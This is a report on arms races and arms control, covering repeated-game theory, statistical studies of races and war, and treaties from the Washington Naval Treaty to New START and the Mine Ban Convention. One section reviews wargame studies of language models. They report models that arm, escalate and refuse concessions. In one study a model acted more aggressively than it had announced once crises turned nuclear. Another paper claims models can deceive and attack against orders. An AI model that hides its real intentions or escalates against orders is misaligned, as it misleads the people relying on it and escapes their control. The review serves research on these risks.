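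GRIT offers another way out because one side makes a conciliatory move without waiting for the other. This would be useful under a cap on autonomy, where states are likely to misread each other because neither can easily see whether the other's drones wait for approval. A state must still be able to tell a mistake from a deliberate policy, because if it forgives every suspected breach, its rival can cheat as safely as against an unconditional cooperator.

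### The first crises played by language models

Researchers can run hundreds of games between language models for the cost of a few sessions with human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight fictional nations and had a single model play all of them in each run. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks and disarmament to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

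Military capacity rose for every model in every scenario. The nations could have disarmed, and the simulation rewarded disarmament with gains in political stability and soft power, the ability to influence others without force. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models treated military spending as a source of power and security. They also suggest that the models learned from writing on international relations that covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down.

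The models differed widely in how much they escalated. Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. In the scenario with no incident, GPT-3.5's average daily score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time.

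All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so these results describe an older generation of models. The design also pushed the nations towards conflict by giving them goals that sometimes clashed, including, for some nations, changing the world order. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study how the models would behave without conflicting goals. They found that models with rival ambitions tend to arm, which does not show that models prefer arms races in general.

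Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model, Mistral 7B. They added fewer than 50 words to its instructions, asking it to think privately about de-escalation before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear attacks disappeared. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

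Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. They tested only one model, and their measure does not record whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation could earn a low escalation score by giving in. Scores still rose over the 14 days. If one added instruction can more than halve escalation, researchers studying disarmament have reason to be cautious, because the simulation's results are as much evidence about the instructions as about rivalry between states.

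### What newer models changed

Payne tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model publicly announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them, even when losing. The most conciliatory action in any game was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

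The games also suggest how an opponent could abuse a strategy like GRIT. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis reached nuclear levels, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. A rival that had learned to trust Claude at low stakes would have been misled when the crisis turned nuclear. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's restraint was genuine, but its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost all four of its games against other models. Osgood's requirement that a state keep the means to retaliate only helps if its rival believes it would use them.

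With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won six of its eight games. It twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because an accident built into the game turned an already extreme choice into the most extreme one. Only the player who suffered such an accident knew it was one, so the opponent had to guess whether a hostile move was deliberate, as with tit-for-tat.

The crises in Payne's simulations had winners and losers, though, and Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that the regimes often faced a first strike or annihilation. A player that expects to be destroyed has little reason to make concessions, so the results are weak evidence about arms reductions between rivals that are not on the brink of war. Semafor also notes that the models were not their developers' best.

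In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) left the goals open and got a different result. Their models played two nuclear powers with a border dispute and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side additional tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when that side had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's games mattered. Still, their results cast doubt on the idea that the models escalate regardless of the game.

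A simpler experiment comes closer to the theory of repeated games. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested four models in a game with the payoff order of the prisoner's dilemma. In each period, a player either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. Chupilkin ran each version 80 times.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of periods | 65% |
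| The same, with public messages | 42.5% |
| Three players, unknown number of periods | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% |

The last result follows a familiar argument. Nobody can punish an attack in the final period, so each player expects one then. That leaves no reason to hold back in the ninth period, and so on back to the first. An arms agreement with a fixed end date could break down in the same way unless both sides expect to renew it.

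Chupilkin attributes the effect of messages to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing suggests another explanation. In both two-player versions with an unknown length, nearly all the attacks came in the first period, before either player could read a message from the other. So most of the difference must come from the players knowing that they would be able to communicate. This would be a reason for rival states to set up a channel before they have anything to announce, but the result may just reflect a more cooperative tone in the instructions.

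In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 25 scenarios in which a state had to decide whether to cooperate with a nuclear arms control agreement. GLM refused in 72 per cent of responses and Gemini in 69 per cent, while ERNIE cooperated in 59 per cent and GPT in 56 per cent. A model's caution in a crisis did not predict whether it would cooperate. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in the crisis scenarios but refused arms control more often than five of the other seven.

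The refusals may partly reflect the lack of a middle option. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject both choices in a small sample of prompts, the models did so in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which is much closer to Osgood's strategy than either original answer. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five repetitions of an arms control question only 65 per cent of the time.

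### From the laboratory to governments

A language model's choice in a game is not evidence of what a government would choose, because the model has no country to lose and nobody has shown that its answers match those of real leaders. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models' answers, though they cite an earlier wargame between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that in open-ended games a model may determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, for example, GPT-3.5 wrote the account of each day's consequences. Matlin argues that such games should not inform policy without an auditable case for their safety, and that they should be used for now to find faults in models that might influence decisions.

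Governments may well consult such models, so the models' failures have some relevance to arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* claims that no agreement could realistically be enforced if both sides used today's models in military decisions, because the models can deceive and can attack against orders. This overstates the problem, since a government can leave such decisions to people, and inspectors can count missiles whatever software the other side consults. The objection is stronger for a cap on autonomy, because that agreement would limit the software itself.

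Experiments with people have the advantage of studying human choices, but a student who trusts the wrong partner loses a little money and can play again, while a state may lose territory or its independence. A state's decision also involves a legislature, armed forces and perhaps an election, and opponents at home can use any step that the rival does not match against the government. Experimenters usually report every move truthfully, whereas rival states hide weapons and suspect each other of hiding more.

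Secrecy makes a first step on autonomy particularly difficult. Osgood's steps have to be reversible enough to be safe, but the rival also has to believe they are real. A state that switches off autonomous targeting in 1,000 drones can switch it back on overnight, so it risks almost nothing and its rival has little reason to respond. Scrapping 100 of those drones in front of foreign observers would have a smaller military effect but be more convincing. To make a software limit equally convincing, the state would have to replace hardware so that the drones could no longer attack without an operator's approval, and then let its rival inspect the work.

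## Statistical studies of arms races, war and arms agreements

Statistical studies examine governments that had territory and lives to lose, unlike players in a laboratory. Researchers have used records of disputes and military budgets since 1816 to test whether a dispute is more likely to end in war after an arms race. If it is, ending a race might make war less likely. Other researchers have counted how often rivals agree to limit their arms and examined which agreements last.

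### Disputes that followed an arms race

Michael Wallace, whose test for an arms race Scharre later applied to AI, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). For each dispute, he fitted a curve to each side's military spending to estimate how fast that spending had been growing, then multiplied the two growth rates. He counted the build-up as an arms race if the product was high. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 escalated to war (82 per cent), compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent).

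Because the index multiplies the two sides' growth rates, it could indicate a race when only one state was arming fast. If both sides' spending grows by 10 per cent a year, the product is 100. It is also 100 if one side's spending grows by 20 per cent and the other's by 5 per cent, a rate Wallace regarded as about normal.

Wallace also counted each pair of opponents in a war separately. A war between two alliances of four countries could appear in his data as 16 wars, although most of those countries joined because their allies were fighting. Most of the support for his result came from the two world wars. Erich Weede criticised the study in 1980, as did several others after him. Diehl could not reproduce its findings in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983). He used 86 disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and counted a race only if both sides' spending had grown by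 at least 8 per cent a year over the three years before the dispute. War followed 3 of the 13 disputes with a race and 9 of the 73 without one. With so few races, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining different definitions of an arms race with different lists of disputes. The association between races and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination. It also held when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. In one test, which applied Diehl's definition to 257 disputes, war followed 14 of 53 disputes with a race and 17 of 204 without one.

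The table adds a more recent count of 2,324 confrontations between rival states, including minor powers. That count uses a provisional measure of mutual build-up. The last column is calculated from the other figures, assuming that without a race, the disputes in the second column would have led to war only as often as those in the third.

| Data | Disputes after a race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars | Wars avoided if races caused the whole difference |
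|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 82% | 4% | 84% |
| Diehl | 23% | 12% | 12% |
| Sample | 26% | 8% | 31% |
| Recent count | 21% | 8% | 6% |

Diehl and Sample found that similar shares of disputes became wars after an arms race, 23 and 26 per cent, but they drew opposite conclusions. Diehl probably had too few cases to detect an effect, so his result is weak evidence that races are harmless. If Wallace's work is excluded, disputes that follow an arms race appear two to three times as likely to become wars as other disputes.

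That is a serious increase for the two states involved, but it explains only a minority of wars, since 180 of the 200 wars in the recent count began without a mutual build-up. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected they had missed some.

The results also depend on how many years researchers allow for a war to begin. Sample found that many pairs of states whose races Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful were at war within five years. If this were true of 4 of the 10 races in Diehl's data that did not lead to war, the rate of war after a race would rise from 23 to 54 per cent. A fair comparison would also apply the five-year limit to disputes without a race, because a longer period includes more wars in both groups.

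### Races that may have prevented a dispute

All of these figures cover only disputes that occurred, so they leave out any arms race that deterred the rivals from having a dispute. This could make arms races look dangerous even if they kept the peace. In the invented example below, 100 pairs of states race and 100 do not.

| | Disputes | Wars | Disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs that race | 10 | 3 | 30% |
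| 100 pairs that do not | 50 | 5 | 10% |

A study of disputes alone could find that arms races triple the risk of a dispute becoming a war, even if pairs of states that race fight fewer wars, because it would leave out races that led to no dispute. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoided this error by identifying arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. It found that rivals in a race had more disputes and more wars. This is stronger evidence against the idea that races keep the peace than a study of disputes alone could provide.

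Benmelech and Monteiro found that even sharp increases in military spending improve deterrence only modestly. If cuts have a similarly small effect, a matched cut would reduce deterrence only slightly. But an average effect doesn't show the point at which a state becomes too weak to defend itself, and in Fearon's model a cut below that point invites an attack.

### Whether races cause wars

States arm when they expect war, so arms races could precede wars without causing them. In another invented case, 100 pairs of states are bitter rivals and 100 are mild rivals. Bitter rivals go to war 30 per cent of the time and mild rivals 5 per cent of the time, whether they race or not, but 80 of the bitter pairs race and 20 of the mild ones do. The 100 pairs that race then have 25 wars, 24 of them between bitter rivals, and the 100 that do not race have 10, 6 of them between bitter rivals. These rates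 of 25 and 10 per cent are close to what Sample found, but in this example ending every race would not prevent any wars.

Some evidence suggests that real races follow this pattern. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* tested when races begin and found them most likely between rivals competing over something both care about a great deal. Such rivals have more reason to fight even without an arms race. A convincing test of whether races lead to war would therefore have to compare states that raced with states that had equally serious quarrels but didn't race.

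Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers should test whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious, meaning that something else caused both, rather than ask only whether the two go together. A race might lead to war directly by frightening a state into striking first, or indirectly by strengthening hardliners at home. Reducing arms could help in either case. If the link is spurious, only settling the quarrel would help, as Richardson thought.

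Researchers still disagree about which it is. Nioutsikos, who studied Greece and Turkey, attributes the stalemate to the difficulty of measuring motives. The same difficulty affected tests of Richardson's equations.

The studies compare states that raced with states that did not, so even if they proved that races cause wars, they would not show that disarming prevents them. Testing that would require comparing races that ended in an arms reduction with similar races that continued, and there have been few reductions. The evidence therefore supports staying out of a race more strongly than it supports any particular way of leaving one.

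### How often rivals agree to limits

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than three every four years. She describes them as only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Her broad definition includes the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany, as well as demilitarised zones and agreements between states on fairly good terms, so voluntary reductions between rivals during an arms race must be much rarer. But the count covers only written agreements, so it misses any cuts that rivals matched without signing anything.

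Counting agreements does not give a success rate, because nobody has an equivalent list of the occasions on which rivals could have agreed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) instead examines negotiations in three settings: the period between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1990. Together, these account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

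| What the states tried to limit | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Spies and press reports | Agreement |
| Armies and air forces between the world wars | Inspections that would have exposed military weaknesses | No agreement |
| American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, 1964 | Surveillance from outside, not yet good enough | No agreement |
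| The same forces in the later SALT I talks | Better satellites | Agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | Inspections almost anywhere | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | Inspections with more limited access | Agreement |
| Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, 1990–2003 | Inspections that would have exposed Saddam Hussein's own security | No agreement |

The pattern fits Coe and Vaynman's theory that states agree only when they can detect cheating without exposing too much. They picked the settings for their variety, so the three successes in seven attempts don't show how often such attempts succeed in general. They also infer from the 40 per cent figure that the problem of inspection explains a substantial portion of all failures to control arms, but that figure is a share of military spending, not of failed negotiations. Some officials may also have cited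 secrecy when they had other reasons for refusing.

The theory would still help a negotiator choose what to limit. In the 1920s, the British observed that commercial and military aviation differed little, and the powers reached no agreement on aircraft. The Altius drone illustrates a similar difficulty with capping autonomy.

### When agreements become possible

In her book, Vaynman argues that rivals are most likely to reach an agreement when political upheaval in one country makes the other less sure of what to expect. States that are certain their rival will cheat do not negotiate at all, so doubt can make an agreement more likely, even though it usually makes cooperation harder.

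In an invented example, a state gains 3 from an agreement if its rival complies and loses 5 if the rival cheats. Intrusive monitoring reduces the loss from cheating to 1, but lowers the state's payoff by 0.5 because it reveals some of the state's own secrets.

| Chance that the rival complies | Average result without monitoring | Average result with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4.2 | −1.1 |
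| 50% | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 |

At 10 per cent, no agreement is worth having. At 50 per cent, the state gains only if the agreement includes intrusive monitoring. At 90 per cent, the drawbacks of monitoring slightly outweigh its benefits. Vaynman's data on agreements from 1816 to 2007 support the argument, because domestic upheaval made an agreement more likely after she controlled for other influences. If a proposal to limit autonomous weapons fails under one government, it may therefore be worth reviving under the next, provided that inspection methods are ready.

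### Whether agreements last

Political change can also end an agreement. Coe and Vaynman note that Germany and Japan abandoned the interwar naval limits after their domestic politics changed. A shift in relative power can have the same effect, because the state that has become stronger may no longer accept terms it agreed to when it was weaker.

The clearest statistical evidence on such shifts concerns military alliances. *Terminating Alliances* followed two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, and estimated separately the risk that an alliance would expire on schedule and the risk that a member would break it. Leaders were more likely to break an alliance after a change in international power, a change in a member's political institutions or the formation of a new alliance with an outsider. They were less likely to break one if they led democracies or if the treaty also covered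 other matters.

Arms agreements could be more fragile than alliances, since allies, unlike rivals, usually share an enemy. The result for treaties that cover several issues is more encouraging. A comparison of 43 arms control negotiations and agreements similarly suggests that narrow agreements are easier to reach but less durable than broad ones. If so, negotiators who want a cap on autonomy to last might combine it with exchanges of information or limits on other weapons, though the talks would take longer.

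It is harder to measure whether an agreement worked than how long it lasted. *Arms control agreements*, a thesis on treaties from 1816 to 1987, compared military spending and conflict before and after the treaties were introduced. Military spending tended to be lower when treaties limiting weapons were introduced than when treaties setting humanitarian rules for war were. Low spending after a treaty limiting weapons may therefore reflect restraint that the parties had already chosen.

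A treaty's legal status is no better as a measure of compliance. The ceasefire plan that ended the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia is formally in force, but Georgia accuses Russia of never having withdrawn its troops as the plan required. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* looked for combinations of conditions that distinguish success from failure in 22 agreements since the First World War. It considered four conditions, including great-power rivalry and whether the agreement demilitarised an area. Each condition is either present or absent, which gives 16 possible combinations. That leaves fewer than two agreements per combination on average, so one misjudged case could change the answer.

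### Why the data would miss a race in autonomy

Most of these studies identify a race from total military spending, but a race in software can happen without much growth in that total. Under the US Senate's bill for 2027, American defence spending would grow at about half of Diehl's threshold, even though the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's budget would rise many times over. In 1998, Crescenzi and Diehl called for less reliance on spending data.

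Counting weapons instead of money would help only a little. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes a record of which states adopted each of 31 technologies, from small arms to combat helicopters and ballistic missiles. Such a record would not change if two states stopped requiring an operator to approve each attack.

Most of the wars in the older data also predate nuclear weapons. Sample's later research suggests that these weapons may weaken the link between arms races and war, which would make the historical rates too high for the United States and China. Those rates might instead be too low if autonomous weapons leave leaders less time to stop a dispute from escalating. To find out, researchers would need to know what each state's software could do in each year, and rivals hide this information from each other.

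## Negotiated reductions made during arms races

Rivals have negotiated too few reductions to support much statistical analysis, but historians have documented the individual cases well. Most of the agreements in the table were between powers that had been arming against each other. Landmines, like autonomous weapons, attack without a person choosing the target, so the table includes the ban on them even though it did not stop an arms race.

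| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage of battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers | Number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Expired in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Warheads on each missile | Led to SALT II, with broader limits, in 1979 |
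| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and other countries' missiles | Collapsed in 2019 |
| START, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range nuclear forces | Stored and shorter-range warheads, and other countries' arsenals | New START expired in February 2026 |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Anti-personnel mines | Anti-vehicle mines | Still in force, but five European members have left |

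### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began competing to build battleships. The American plans of 1916 to 1919 would have produced a fleet of 50 modern battleships. In 1920 the Japanese parliament authorised the ships for a fleet of eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. In 1921 Britain planned four battleships and four battlecruisers, with four more battleships to follow. None of the three countries could easily pay for these ships. Congress disapproved of the American expansion, Britain was cutting its budget, and the head of the Japanese delegation feared that a race against American industry would cause an economic crisis.

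At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt to building battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of these ships each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The United States had to give up 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. Many of them were unfinished, so the treaty worked partly by preventing ships from being completed.

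The ratio mattered most to Japan. Its navy expected to fight the American Pacific and Atlantic fleets one after the other and wanted 70 per cent of total American strength. If the Americans divided their ships equally, Japan would then outnumber the first fleet by 7 to 5. The treaty gave Japan 60 per cent, which reduced that advantage to 6 to 5. Japan accepted partly because Britain and the United States agreed not to build new bases in much of the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's messages, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. He got a better bargain for the United States, but perhaps a less durable one, because many Japanese officers resented the ratio from the start.

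The treaty did not provide for inspections. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of attempts to control weapons since ancient times, suggests that the powers may have expected to observe each other's shipbuilding themselves. This worked better for the number of ships than for their size, because foreign observers could count ships in harbour but could not weigh them. Italy built cruisers more than 1,000 tons over the limit, and then battleships of over 40,000 tons when the maximum was 35,000, while claiming that its ships complied.

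Competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. No navy wanted to build anything smaller, so the maximum became the standard size for these "treaty cruisers". Japan also designed an aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to weigh less than 10,000 tons because the treaty did not count carriers that small. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to extend the limits to smaller warships, and the powers closed these gaps only with the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Even before then, building cruisers instead of battleships had not cancelled the reduction, because a treaty cruiser was less than a third of the size of the largest permitted battleship.

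Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed two years later. By then, Japanese ultranationalists who opposed the treaty's ratio of fleet sizes had gained influence. France had also exceeded its allowance for new battleships. When Britain objected, France replied that Britain had itself undermined the Treaty of Versailles by signing a naval agreement with Germany in 1935.

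Scharre and Lamberth credit the naval agreements with 14 years of restraint. The agreements left Japan's grievance unresolved, but they gave its rivals time to prepare for a breakout, because Japan had to give two years' notice and then needed years to build a battleship. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed a further treaty with a clause that would raise their limits if Japan stayed outside.

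### SALT I

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to deploy long-range nuclear missiles on land and in submarines. Their interim agreement of 1972, known as SALT I, froze launcher numbers rather than reducing them. It stopped the construction of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and allowed new submarine launchers only as replacements for older ones. A separate treaty restricted missile defences, which might otherwise have led each side to build more missiles to overcome them.

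The two powers checked each other's compliance with satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors on the ground. This suited SALT I's limit on launchers because satellites can photograph missile silos. The treaty did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which such photographs don't show. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts how the powers put more warheads on each missile so that they could hit several targets at once.

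An invented example shows why this form of substitution was dangerous. Two states have 100 missiles each, all in silos, and one warhead is enough to destroy a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, a state that tries to destroy all the other's missiles must fire all its own. If every missile carries three, it can target all 100 silos with 34 missiles and keep 66 in reserve. Neither state has added a launcher, so both have kept to the agreement, but each now has a much stronger reason to strike first in a crisis.

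SALT I froze the number of missile launchers because its negotiators could check them, but each side still added warheads. A limit on the number of autonomous weapons could fail in the same way if states competed over software instead. Still, without the SALT I freeze, each side could have added launchers as well as warheads.

SALT II, signed in 1979, set broader limits on the aircraft and missiles that carry nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth think that each successful treaty of the Cold War probably made the next more likely. This is plausible, but two governments with a lasting interest in limits might have signed several treaties even if none had made the next more likely. The treaty on missile defences lasted until 2002. The United States had announced its withdrawal the year before because of missiles in North Korea and Iran, which the treaty did not cover.

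### The INF Treaty

In 1987, after seven years of negotiations, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles could reach their targets with very little warning. Both sides destroyed all the missiles they had in this class.

The treaty provided for on-site inspections, but the banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* explains that experts built a detector to tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors could then identify a missile without learning much else about it, which is the kind of compromise that makes an agreement possible in Coe and Vaynman's theory.

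The ban left the two powers free to put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, and every other country free to build them on land. In 2007 Russia began to complain that the treaty did not restrict China, and American strategists had similar worries about Chinese missiles.

Russia was known by 2012 to have tested missiles prohibited by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014, threatened to withdraw in 2018, and left in 2019 after both sides had suspended their obligations. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the victim of cheating retaliates as soon as it discovers the violation. A real government may wait because it hopes to persuade its rival to comply again, or because it values what remains of the agreement. Waiting can save a treaty after a misunderstanding, but it also lets a cheating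 state keep its advantage for years.

The treaty still kept these missiles out of both arsenals for most of its 32 years. Russia's violations were the immediate reason it collapsed, but the rise of a third missile power had already made it less attractive to both parties.

### START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 required actual cuts in long-range nuclear forces, going beyond earlier limits. A 2002 treaty reduced the arsenals further but had no verification system of its own. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for sweeping on-site inspections (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026).

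These limits covered less than half of each arsenal. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed on long-range systems. That is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty did not cap the other 2,300 or so warheads, which are in storage or meant for shorter-range weapons. American officials objected in particular to the lack of limits on Russia's tactical nuclear weapons.

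Inspections under New START ended long before the treaty's limits did. The United States and Russia stopped them in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying he could not allow American inspectors into Russian nuclear sites. Russia also stopped exchanging the data the treaty required, but both governments said they were still observing the numerical limits.

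If they were telling the truth, the cap held for more than five years without on-site inspections. For nearly four of those years, Russia was fighting a full-scale war against a country that the United States was arming. Satellites probably helped, since neither side could have built many new silos unseen. Moving stored warheads onto existing missiles would have been much harder to detect, so outsiders can be less sure that both sides kept to the warhead limit. Donald Trump later claimed that Russia had been "grossly" violating the treaty.

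New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump ignored the offer and called for a new treaty that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the US official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. Russia replied that any wider agreement should also cover Britain and France.

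The Los Angeles Times reports that China's arsenal has grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. This growth complicates a reduction even though China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. If the United States insisted on matching Russia and China combined, while each of them insisted on matching the United States, no ceiling could satisfy all three. If Russia and China had 1,550 warheads each, the United States would want 3,100, and the other two would then want 3,100 as well. China rejects equal treatment because it wants the United States and Russia to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limit, as Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

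The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said that both sides saw a need to start talks as soon as possible. Nearly eight months later, its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, complained that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen, China. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration contained no deadline, format or commitment to a treaty (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). Xi also proposed a channel for communication in a crisis. In Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association says the summit could at best begin a process leading to sustained negotiations. No treaty currently limits the American,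 Russian or Chinese nuclear arsenals.

### The Mine Ban Convention

The Mine Ban Convention offers some evidence of whether states will give up a weapon that attacks without a human decision. An anti-personnel mine goes off when a person comes near or touches it. It is far simpler than an autonomous drone, but the soldier who lays it also does not know whom it will kill, or when.

The campaign against mines grew out of the harm they did to civilians. States were not racing to acquire these weapons. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. A 1980 protocol had tried to regulate their use, for example by requiring armies to mark certain minefields, but many armies ignored it. When the protocol's members met in 1995, only 14 states supported a ban, and any change required every member's consent. Supporters of a ban then negotiated outside that forum, and 122 states signed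 a convention banning mines in 1997.

The Ottawa Convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Scharre and Lamberth report that states have destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals, and that 158 states had no stockpile left by 2016. Members report on the destruction of their stocks, but the convention has no formal inspection system. It does not ban anti-vehicle mines, including those with devices that kill a person who tampers with them.

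Several of the most heavily armed states never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines. The American Society of International Law lists the United States, China, India and Israel among them, and Russia has not joined either. The ban may still have influenced some non-members. In 2014, for example, the United States pledged not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula.

Members that bordered Russia had given up a weapon that their most likely enemy kept. Lithuania joined in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia in 2005 and Finland in 2012, and Poland followed (Delval and Rogers, 2025, *Legality and Reality*). All five began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawal. Baltic Sentinel summarises their reason as a significant increase in the military threat to NATO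 members that border Russia and Belarus. Estonia's formal notice, which the United Nations (2025) circulated, cites "the deteriorated security situation".

A state's withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect six months after it gives notice. According to MAG, a charity that clears mines, the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland were due to follow on 10 January and 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals needlessly put civilians at risk.

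The five countries that have left the Ottawa landmine convention all border Russia, and most of its roughly 160 members have stayed. The withdrawals are strong evidence that a ban that the main military powers have not joined may not survive a serious threat from one of them. They are weaker evidence against mutual reduction, because Russia had never accepted the ban.

Destroying the stocks also had a lasting effect. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that Finland and Lithuania planned to start making mines in 2026 to supply themselves. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the treaty in May 2025 (Brussels Signal, 2025), at least half a year before the planned start of production. If the two states had instead agreed to switch off a software feature, they could have restored it on the day they left.

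### What separated success from failure

Scharre and Lamberth judge an agreement by whether it restrained what states did. They argue that success depends on whether states want a limit and can keep it. States want a limit more if the weapon seems horrible or destabilising and less if it is useful in war, and usefulness usually matters most to them. Whether they can keep a limit depends on the other four criteria in the table. Most of the examples come from the survey.

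| Criterion | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's horror or danger outweighs its military value | Lasers that blind permanently: armies may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily | Nuclear weapons: their owners consider them too useful to give up |
| The line is clear | Poison gas in the Second World War: no gas at all | Bombing in the same war: military targets only, many of them inside cities |
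| States can comply | Expanding bullets: soldiers can use ordinary ones | Submarines: they had to surface to warn merchant ships |
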